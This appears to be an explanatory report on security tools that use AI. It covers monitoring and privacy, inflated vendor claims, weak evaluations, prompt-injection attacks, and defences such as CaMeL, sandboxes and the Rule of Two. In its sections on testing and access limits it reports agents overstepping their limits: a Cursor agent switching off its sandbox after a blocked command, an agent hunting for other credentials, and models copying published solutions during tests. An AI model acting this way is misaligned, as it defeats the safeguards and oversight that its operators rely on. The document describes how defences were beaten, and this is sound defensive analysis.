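A tool that looks for unusual behaviour needs a record of usual behaviour, so it has to monitor everyone, including thousands of people whom nobody suspects. In a hospital, the records might cover when each person logs in, which patients' files they open and which websites they visit. A manager could use these records to work out who comes in late, who has been reading a trade union's website and who has looked up a clinic. Staff can rarely refuse to be monitored, because they need the job. The security team may have no interest in any of this, but someone else can ask for the records for another purpose.

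Schools have faced the same objection. *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) reports that current and former students in Kansas sued the district over Gaggle, an outside service that uses AI to monitor what students do on school systems. The students call this monitoring "drag-net searches and seizures" of their files. Unlike an ordinary search, a service like this checks everyone's work for something suspicious without first having a reason to suspect them.

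Gunshot detectors may also record speech. Tuccille cites a 2019 review by New York University's Policing Project, which judged the risk of voice surveillance "extremely low in practice". But he also cites a 2022 Bloomberg report that the sensors can capture ordinary conversation within 30 to 45 feet. Prosecutors have used such recordings in a handful of cases.

Analyst assistants spread personal data further if they run on another company's model. The assistant sends each log entry to the model's provider in a prompt. One entry might contain a nurse's name, her location and the patient whose record she opened. The provider keeps a copy for as long as its terms allow, and the assistant's vendor may keep another. These copies can leak, and the Mythos 5 incident showed that even a security vendor's database is not safe.

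A hospital can reduce this risk by replacing names with consistent codes before it sends any data. The assistant can still assess whether a 3 a.m. login by "user 4417" from a new device is unusual, and only the hospital can look up who that user is. Codes work less well for free text, such as email subject lines, and a person's shift pattern may identify them anyway. Running a model on the hospital's own computers avoids the transfer, but the hospital has to maintain the model and may have to accept a weaker one.

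### The case for collecting more

Defenders have good reasons to want all these records. At the moment of login, an intruder with a stolen password looks like its owner, and defenders can often tell the two apart only by checking the owner's past behaviour. Monitoring can also protect privacy, since a hospital that doesn't record who opens patients' files can't catch an employee who reads a neighbour's.

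Some intrusions also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic was able to find the early Opus 4.6 incident months later because it had kept the transcripts.

Collecting more data can also protect innocent people from false alarms. Suppose the hospital also records which device each login comes from, and acts only when a flagged login comes from an unfamiliar device. If 90% of flagged attacks but only 1% of flagged harmless logins come from unfamiliar devices, the hospital is left with about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones a day. Each day it misses one more attack but avoids bothering about 990 people. A post on intrusion detection published by O'Reilly, a technology company, makes the related recommendation that security teams improve the quality of their logs as well as tune their detectors.

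The gain comes from acting only when both signs appear. If the hospital instead bought ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and acted on any single alarm, it could get close to 10,000 false alarms a day. Collecting more data is therefore easiest to defend when the organisation can show which false alarms the extra data removes.

A privacy measure may have made Roseville's plate readers less accurate. Police there found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and felonies in 2023 and 2024. The city had set the cameras to photograph only the backs of vehicles to avoid capturing drivers' faces. Flock partly blames this unusual set-up, but it also blames older hardware and cameras that were too high and too far away, so it is unclear how much the privacy setting contributed.

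The 71% isn't the error rate for all plates, as Davis Vanguard explains. Few cars are stolen, so even if a camera misreads only a small share of plates, a large share of its alerts can still be for innocent drivers. Officers have to check each alert before they act, and the department knew of no wrongful stops.

### What vendors promise

Flock replies that under optimal conditions its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly. But a driver needs the whole plate to be right. At exactly 96%, with independent errors, the software would read all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 75% of the time, so the per-character figure can mislead a buyer even if it is accurate.

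The FTC went further in November 2024 and accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims. Evolv's Express scanners use AI to screen people at entrances, and more than 800 US schools had them. According to the agency, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In practice, they flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and in October 2022 one missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing.

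After the stabbing, school officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement doesn't define that rate. It could be the share of students carrying nothing dangerous who set off the scanner, in which case a school of 1,000 would stop about 500 students every morning. It could also be the share of alarms that were false, which would be far better than most detectors of rare threats achieve. The first reading is more likely, because Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, much as they would with an ordinary metal detector.

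The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its accuracy, its false alarm rates or the results of its tests. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The right to cancel probably mattered more to those schools, since the contracts generally ran for several years.

The FTC has since changed direction on AI. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. The agency now pursues fewer cases over what an AI product can do, but it still pursues false statements about such products. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* (August 2026) reaches the same view.

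Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025. Many recent cases concern sales to other businesses, which is how companies sell most security tools. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for others to use.

Regulators act on only some claims, while others influence public spending. Flock's chief executive said in 2026 that its technology had helped clear just over a million crimes in the previous year. CBS News examined the figure in *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026), and a Flock spokesman said the most precise description was that the company had "supported approximately 1 million investigations and incidents". In its notes, Flock describes its numbers as "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

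Police in Costa Mesa, California, cited Flock's estimate that its technology assisted in 20% of cleared cases when they recommended keeping a contract worth $151,800 a year. The city council voted 6–1 in July to keep the cameras and renegotiate. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, who supports the technology, dismissed the company's statistics but thinks academic research points to a smaller effect.

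## Can testing show that the tool is trustworthy?

A security tool has to work on ordinary data, withstand attackers, and do little damage when it fails. A high score on one of these is little evidence about the other two. Advertised accuracy figures usually measure performance only on ordinary data, so a vendor can test a tool honestly and still publish a figure that misleads buyers.

### Tests on ordinary data

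The simplest test is to run a detector on files it has not seen before and count its mistakes. The result is misleading if those files differ from the ones customers will have. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* with Drebin, a linear detector for Android apps. Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware when they tested it on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless in both cases. One of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless was the web address of Google Play, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

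Arp and colleagues call this error sampling bias, and found it at least partly present in 90% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. They found data snooping, which means training a tool on information it would not have in practice, in 73%. Every paper contained at least three of the ten errors they looked for. All 49 of the papers' authors who replied to a survey accepted that their own work might contain at least one.

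With malware detectors, the information often comes from the future. Researchers commonly shuffle their files, hold back a tenth for testing, train on the rest, and repeat until every file has served as a test. A detector tested on files from 2015 may then have trained on files from 2018, including close relatives of the malware it has to catch. A sound test keeps the dates in order:

time(s) < time(t) for every training file s and every test file t.

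*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of breaking this rule on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, using Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the same features as Drebin.

| How they ran the test | Drebin's F1 | DeepDrebin's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled files, 10% malware | 85 | 84 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018, 10% malware | 47 | 36 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018, 90% malware | 80 | 84 |

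Keeping the dates in order roughly halved the scores. Neither detector was retrained during the four test years, so a product that its vendor updates every month should score above 47. But shuffling the dates hides the ageing completely, so a buyer would not know that retraining mattered.

The 90% figures come from a different error. Kan and colleagues collected estimates that only about one Android app in ten is malicious. If researchers fill their data with malware, the detector has few harmless apps to flag by mistake, so its F1 score rises even though it works no better for customers. Real attacks are also rare in a hospital or a school, so false alarms would make up a larger share of a tool's alerts there than in such a test.

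Tests of language models can go wrong in further ways. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine errors and found at least one in every paper. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the errors. In one experiment, leaking 20% of the test data into a model's training raised its F1 by about 8 to 11 points. Buyers can rarely rule out such a leak, because many developers no longer disclose their training data. A model may also receive only part of the code it has to judge. The study found that 49% of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit in this research, so a test could mark a model wrong, or right by luck, on a flaw missing from its input.

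A security agent with internet access can look up the answers to a test. Hamin and Edelman discuss this problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. When CAISI ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution published online, and one in which o3 did. The scores alone would not have revealed these cases, which CAISI found by analysing transcripts of the runs.

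### What a clean attack test can prove

Suppose a vendor sends its analyst assistant 300 hostile messages and none of them works. Let p be the chance that any one message succeeds. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The vendor can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. After n clean tries, this limit is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean tries.

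An attacker who makes k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, so within a day a patient attacker could still compromise an assistant that got a perfect score on the vendor's test.

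Repeated tries are not always independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The attacks had five goals, ranging from sending an untrusted address a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. A single try succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% after 25 tries. If each try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some of the attacks must have failed on nearly every attempt. The agent rarely completed the file theft, but that would do far more harm than a stray email. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

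The calculation also assumes that the vendor's 300 messages are a random sample of what attackers will send, but nobody has such a sample. Testers can overlook a whole kind of failure, as Anthropic's did when they tested its models before release and did not foresee that the models would attack real systems. Attackers can also study the defence before they write their messages.

### Attackers who adapt

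CAISI tried this on the Claude agent. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI developed new attacks against this model using one set of office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's set-up.

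In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from coaxing harmful material out of a model. Most had been published with attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that write a batch of candidate attacks, score the results, keep the most promising and write new ones from them. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to break it, and their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the 12.

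| Defence | Attack success on fixed tests | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Markers that separate trusted text from the rest | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

Markers also worked fairly well in Shayoni and colleagues' network tests, but those tests used planted messages fixed in advance. An attacker who adapted the messages would probably do much better.

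One defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. On the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material, and MELON blocks the action. The attack program beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. With full knowledge of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time by writing messages that told the model not to take the harmful action if it had only been asked for a summary.

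Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of defences and tasks, compared with 69% for the search program. CAISI later analysed another public competition, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The average was about 19,000 attempts per model, enough to expose weaknesses that a test with 300 messages would usually miss. In *PIArena*, a platform for comparing defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also note that many defences first reported as effective later turned out to have limited robustness.

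Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether anyone could break each defence, and didn't try to measure how little effort it would take. That effort matters to a buyer, since a filter that stops careless attackers and takes the others a day's work to get past is worth having, particularly if failed attempts raise an alarm. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have this sort of value. In their view, though, a test can't prove a defence robust. It can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so a result means more the harder the testers tried.

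### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers also use successful attacks for adversarial training of language models, as they do for malware detectors. In November 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology published evidence that training with a tool that finds more attacks may not produce a stronger defence.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks new to both. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with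 27.5% for the other copy.

There were only 40 test tasks, however. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that 19 tasks were hijacked against 11, and that the researchers picked the 40 because simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on them. A difference of eight tasks could be chance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, while supervised training makes it copy recorded examples of good behaviour. They also built their own attack tool.

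| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | The researchers' own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 hijacked | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those three the results differed by only one or two tasks. This is good evidence that extra attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they make it worse.

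He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept finding the same attack. Once a tool discovers a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it can collect rewards by rewording that trick thousands of times. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these compare only wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied theirs by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The new tool instead earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't used before. It collected the most attacks against Qwen3-4B, 8,299, and gave the best defence in all four comparisons, so having many attacks did no harm when they were varied. The explanation isn't proven, because the tools differ in other ways and nobody has checked the program that judges variety against human judgement.

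The supervised copies look safest in the table, but some also became less useful. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before any training and only about 16% after supervised training on either older collection. An agent that does less gives attackers fewer chances to hijack it. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard held the hijacking rate for Qwen3-4B to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the filter discarded any flagged document entirely. With the complete PIPETTE defence, the hijacking rate was 1.43% and the agent finished 58% of tasks. Testers should therefore also report how much of its job the tool still does.

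Attackers who could rewrite their messages about 250 times per task hijacked the PIPETTE agents on at most 4 of the 40 tasks, and one attack method never succeeded against Llama-8B. Even with no hijackings in 40 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, by the same calculation as before. The attackers also ran on a small model, which may have limited them. They beat Meta-SecAlign on at most 12.5% of tasks, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. The two tests used different tasks, and perhaps different versions of the defence, but with a gap that wide it is hard to treat either figure as a measure of the defence alone.

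A large test set can still be narrow. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt injections by nine properties, such as whether the text comes from a trusted source, is visible to the user, or takes effect only under some condition. Most of the nine public benchmarks it examines cover a small part of the possibilities, and 13% of the pairings between categories appear in none of them. When the researchers altered 40 existing test cases to fill such gaps, some of the altered cases revealed successful attacks that the originals had not.

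### An update that nobody tried first

A tool can also do great damage with no attacker involved. On July 19, 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike updated its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, as some of Symantec's antivirus code did. The update made Windows crash, and Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a study that monitored hospitals' internet services from outside, detected downtime at 759 US hospitals. More than half of the affected services had no clinical role or could not be classified.

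The crash was caused by a set of rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, not by Falcon's AI models. CrowdStrike sends these rules out separately so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule, introduced in February 2024, which had 21 fields although the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the 12 fixed cases in the automated tests all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

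One of the new rules in July did need a particular value there. The program that checks rules before release was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, so it approved the rule. Each sensor that received the rule then tried to read past the end of its list, and the error crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had some reason for confidence, because the rule type had passed a stress test in March and the company had then released four sets of these rules without trouble, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). But four clean releases are weak evidence of reliability. Even if each had carried an independent risk, a failure rate of one in two would still have been compatible with them at 95% confidence. They also weren't independent tests of the fault, because all of them used the same wildcard.

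CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet connected, but many others were already stuck in a restart loop. About 99% of the Windows sensors were not back online until July 29.

### Releasing in stages

CrowdStrike already had a safer procedure for new versions of the sensor itself. It installed them on its own computers first, then gave them to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It skipped these steps for the rules, although the rules could crash the same computers.

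In a staged release, engineers first send a change to a small group of machines, called a canary, and watch for crashes, slow performance or a sudden jump in false alarms. If nothing goes wrong, they send it to a larger group, called a ring, and watch again. If something does go wrong, they roll back to the previous version. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has adopted this method for its rules and lets customers decide when and where to install them. If it had first sent the July rules to 1% of the affected computers and stopped at the first crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

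Small groups are good at exposing faults that affect every computer. Rare faults need larger groups. By the 3/n rule again, a group needs about 3,000 computers to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one in 1,000. A detector with a planted backdoor would probably pass every stage. Each stage also delays protection for everyone still waiting, so companies tend to exempt their fastest defences from staged release.

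### What the tool does when it breaks

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had such an exemption. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be an automated program. The model depends on a file that lists its features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to its entire network to keep up with attackers.

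On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software had a limit of 200 features and normally used about 60 (Cloudflare, 2025). The faulty file exceeded the limit and crashed the software, so visitors to many websites got error pages. Because some of the rebuilt files were still good, the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack. They took about three hours to restore most traffic by putting back an earlier version of the file.

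Sites on an older version of the software stayed up, but every visitor received a score of zero, and customers with rules to block bots turned away many real people. The model had not changed in either case, so no test of its accuracy would have predicted the outage.

Cloudflare has since changed its software so that, when it gets a bad configuration, it keeps using the last version that worked if it can. The company calls this "fail stale". Otherwise each product either fails open, letting traffic through without the check, or fails closed, blocking it. Unlike an ordinary rollback, keeping the last good version on each machine doesn't require the machine to be working well enough to receive a repair.

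Whether a security tool should allow or block activity when it fails depends on what it guards. A hospital might let staff log in when its login detector breaks, but hold back new software until its code scanner is working again. Attackers can exploit either choice, by breaking the login detector to get in unseen or the code scanner to stop urgent updates. They have tried this with planted text that made some AI scanners refuse to read a file. Before relying on a tool, a buyer can disconnect its model or send it a damaged file, then check what gets through and whether anyone receives an alert.

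## How much do access limits and human approval protect?

No model in the public competition that CAISI analysed withstood every attack, so organisations have to assume that attackers will sometimes mislead their agents. The damage then depends on what the agent can reach and whether a person or another program checks its actions before they take effect.

### An agent with three powers

Suppose a company uses an agent to review code that strangers contribute to its open-source project. The agent reads the contributed files, has the password to a private test database, and posts its findings on the project's public discussion page. An attacker contributes a file with a note that gets the agent to include the password in its next comment, where the attacker can read it.

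This theft needs all three powers, so the company can stop it by removing any one of them.

| Power removed | What an attacker can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' files | Take over an employee's account and plant the note there | Review of the code that most needs it |
| Holding secrets | Make the agent post false findings, or misuse its internet connection | Tests that need the database |
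| Sending data out | Persuade the agent that a dangerous file is safe | Automatic replies to contributors, and tests that download other software |

Taking away a security tool's access to hostile material would usually defeat its purpose, so the company could instead split the work into two sessions. One would read the files and post comments but hold no password. The other would run the tests with the password but without an internet connection, and would report only whether they passed. An attacker could still learn a little by submitting code that passes or fails depending on part of the password, but stealing the password this way would take many submissions.

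Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a general rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. The rule also allows one-way switches. For example, an agent could start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

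The third property covers changes such as locking an account, as well as sending data out. An agent that responds to intrusions normally reads logs containing text written by attackers, sees staff records and acts on accounts. It therefore has all three properties and needs supervision under Meta's rule.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or lesser results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in its answers. For a security tool, a false "no flaws found" may be what the attacker wants. Meta also expects no meaningful harm from hijacking an agent that has no sensitive access, which holds in a closed test environment but is too optimistic for an agent with an open internet connection. The Claude models that entered real companies' systems during exercises had no access to those systems at the start.

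### Narrow access that expires

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. The code reviewer might get a password that lets it read the test database but not change it, and no access to anything else.

The agent should also have its own account rather than borrow an employee's. If ten agents and a programmer share one login, the logs show the same name for all of them, and staff can't shut out one without shutting out the rest. A separate account is not enough, however. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential, such as a password or digital key, may open a system without establishing what its holder is authorised to do there. It tells security teams to check on whose behalf an agent acts.

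Credentials should also expire quickly, because agents tend to leave them where others can find them. When users of Claude Code approved a command and chose not to be asked again, the program saved the whole command, including any password in it, to a file in the project's folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of such files on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets, including the owner password of a medical-records database. Scanners that look for leaked keys often missed these secrets, because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word. A password that expired after an hour would usually have been useless by the time anyone found it.

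Agents can also look for access that nobody gave them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. Giving an agent a password with limited access therefore protects little if a password with broader access is stored on the same machine.

Many developers try to limit agents by writing rules, such as "never publish secrets", in a file that the model reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of these security rules Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%, but only about 35% of its matches agreed with human labels, so the true share is probably nearer 6%. Built-in controls can block a command, a location or a web domain, but they can't detect whether a file contains a secret or whether a change respects what a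 colleague agreed to yesterday. For those rules, the developer depends on the model to obey, and an attacker tries to make it disobey.

### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox enforces its limits outside the model, so a hostile file can't remove them by misleading the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, describes Claude Code's sandbox, which isolates the commands the agent runs from the network and much of the computer. The agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. A misled AI code reviewer could still ruin its own copy of the project, but it couldn't alter other programs on the machine.

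Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An attacker can also leak data through a permitted connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker who hijacks it can have it put secrets in a plausible message, and the sandbox will let the message through.

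Sandboxes also contain ordinary programming errors. Noma Labs found one in the web page preview in Claude Code's desktop program, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. Three layers of protection surrounded the preview, but unusually large files took a different path through the program and skipped one of them. The researchers also found ways around the other two. After Anthropic blocked one way through, the researchers found another, which Anthropic has since closed.

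The security firm Forever found similar security flaws in the built-in browsers of five coding assistants. As Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) explains, each vendor had loosened the usual browser rules so that its assistant could preview or read pages, which in every case let a page or file reach the computer behind the browser. Two of the products had no fix as of October 29.

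In the most worrying result, a web page tricked a Cursor user into approving a harmful command, and the sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to change their own limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs with agents, lets them edit files in the user's project freely. It always requires approval for writes elsewhere in the user's home folder, because those could change the agents' permissions.

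### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem earlier, by preventing the model that reads a hostile file from choosing what happens next, even if the file misleads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program to carry out the request. A second, quarantined model can summarise the untrusted material or pick out facts from it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply security policies, such as blocking text derived from a password from being posted on a public page.

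In an ordinary agent, the model M chooses each action a_t from the user's request u and everything it has read so far:

a_t = M(u, d₁, …, d_{t−1}).

In CaMeL, the planner P first turns the request alone into a program π, and the program determines the actions:

π = P(u), and a_t = π(d₁, …, d_{t−1}).

The data can still decide which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. If the code reviewer's program only fetches files, has the quarantined model read them, and posts the findings, a note planted in those files can't make it send an email.

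Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with 949 attacks on each of five models in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. They divided the work among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In a separate test of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

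Against attacks fixed in advance, CaMeL seems to give those two models little protection for the usefulness they lose. Without it, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. But attacks that adapt can succeed more often. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that rewrote its attacks after learning only whether they had worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini let 28% of the adapted ones through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

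Much of that loss comes from planning before seeing the data. The planner has to know the data's format in advance and can't revise the plan if the data is unexpected. Requests such as "do everything on my to-do list" are especially hard to plan for, because the list determines the actions. Ma and colleagues found that these requests were also the most vulnerable to attack. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests that left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more precise kinds.

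Investigating an intrusion is this kind of open-ended request, since each step depends on what the last one found. CaMeL is therefore probably better suited to routine jobs, such as checking every incoming file and posting a result, than to responding to attacks.

It also protects less against false data than against planted instructions. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, an attacker can change the account number on the bill without adding any action to the plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on data succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with normal policies. None succeeded against a stricter version that also tracked indirect influences on each value. According to the study, complete policies are much harder to write for real organisations than for a benchmark.

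Protecting each agent separately also isn't enough when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in its database. A coordinator got job applicants' details from a database agent and told a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The planted instruction ended up in the summary, which the messaging agent received as part of its orders, so that agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

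The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, an approach similar to the fix for SQL injection. No attack succeeded after this change, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

### Safe steps that add up to a leak

Commercial agents have a similar weakness where one stage hands work to the next. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own public code projects, using the settings the companies supply. He told Help Net Security in July 2026 (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that most of the problems were in the harness, the software around a model that runs its commands and decides which ones need approval.

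In Anthropic's project, a bot read a stranger's bug report and took commands from it. The harness approved them because they looked safe, then posted their output on the public discussion page, as it normally did. The output included secrets. Each decision was reasonable by itself, but because the harness published the results, commands that only read data also sent it out. The agent therefore had all three of the powers in Meta's rule.

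Anthropic patched each flaw that Meged reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding others. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without connecting to an attacker's server or writing any files. He argues that each patch closed a single route while the harness continued to trust earlier decisions without rechecking them.

The other two cases also involved misplaced trust. Google's harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's project, one stage could leave a file that the next stage read as trusted instructions. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all three companies responded with fixes and Google changed its trust model for agents that run unattended.

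SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* adds that Novee found similar settings in more than 100 other public projects. Meged advises companies to trace every path by which an agent's output reaches a later stage with different privileges. Novee also recommends limiting what the agent's credentials can do, which reduces the damage from untraced paths.

### How well people check a machine

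When access limits can't settle whether an action is safe, the decision usually goes to a person. Automation bias weakens that check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. An analyst who never looks at suppressed alerts risks errors of omission.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review focused on healthcare. Most studies found that software giving advice to clinicians improved performance overall, but it also introduced new errors that people often failed to recognise. A tool can therefore be worth using even if it causes some mistakes.

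Estimates of how much wrong AI suggestions mislead human reviewers vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

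In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 560 cases include those where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher than 7%. The pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which is a known way to reduce overreliance.

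The results also depend on who takes part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies that found a strong effect paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

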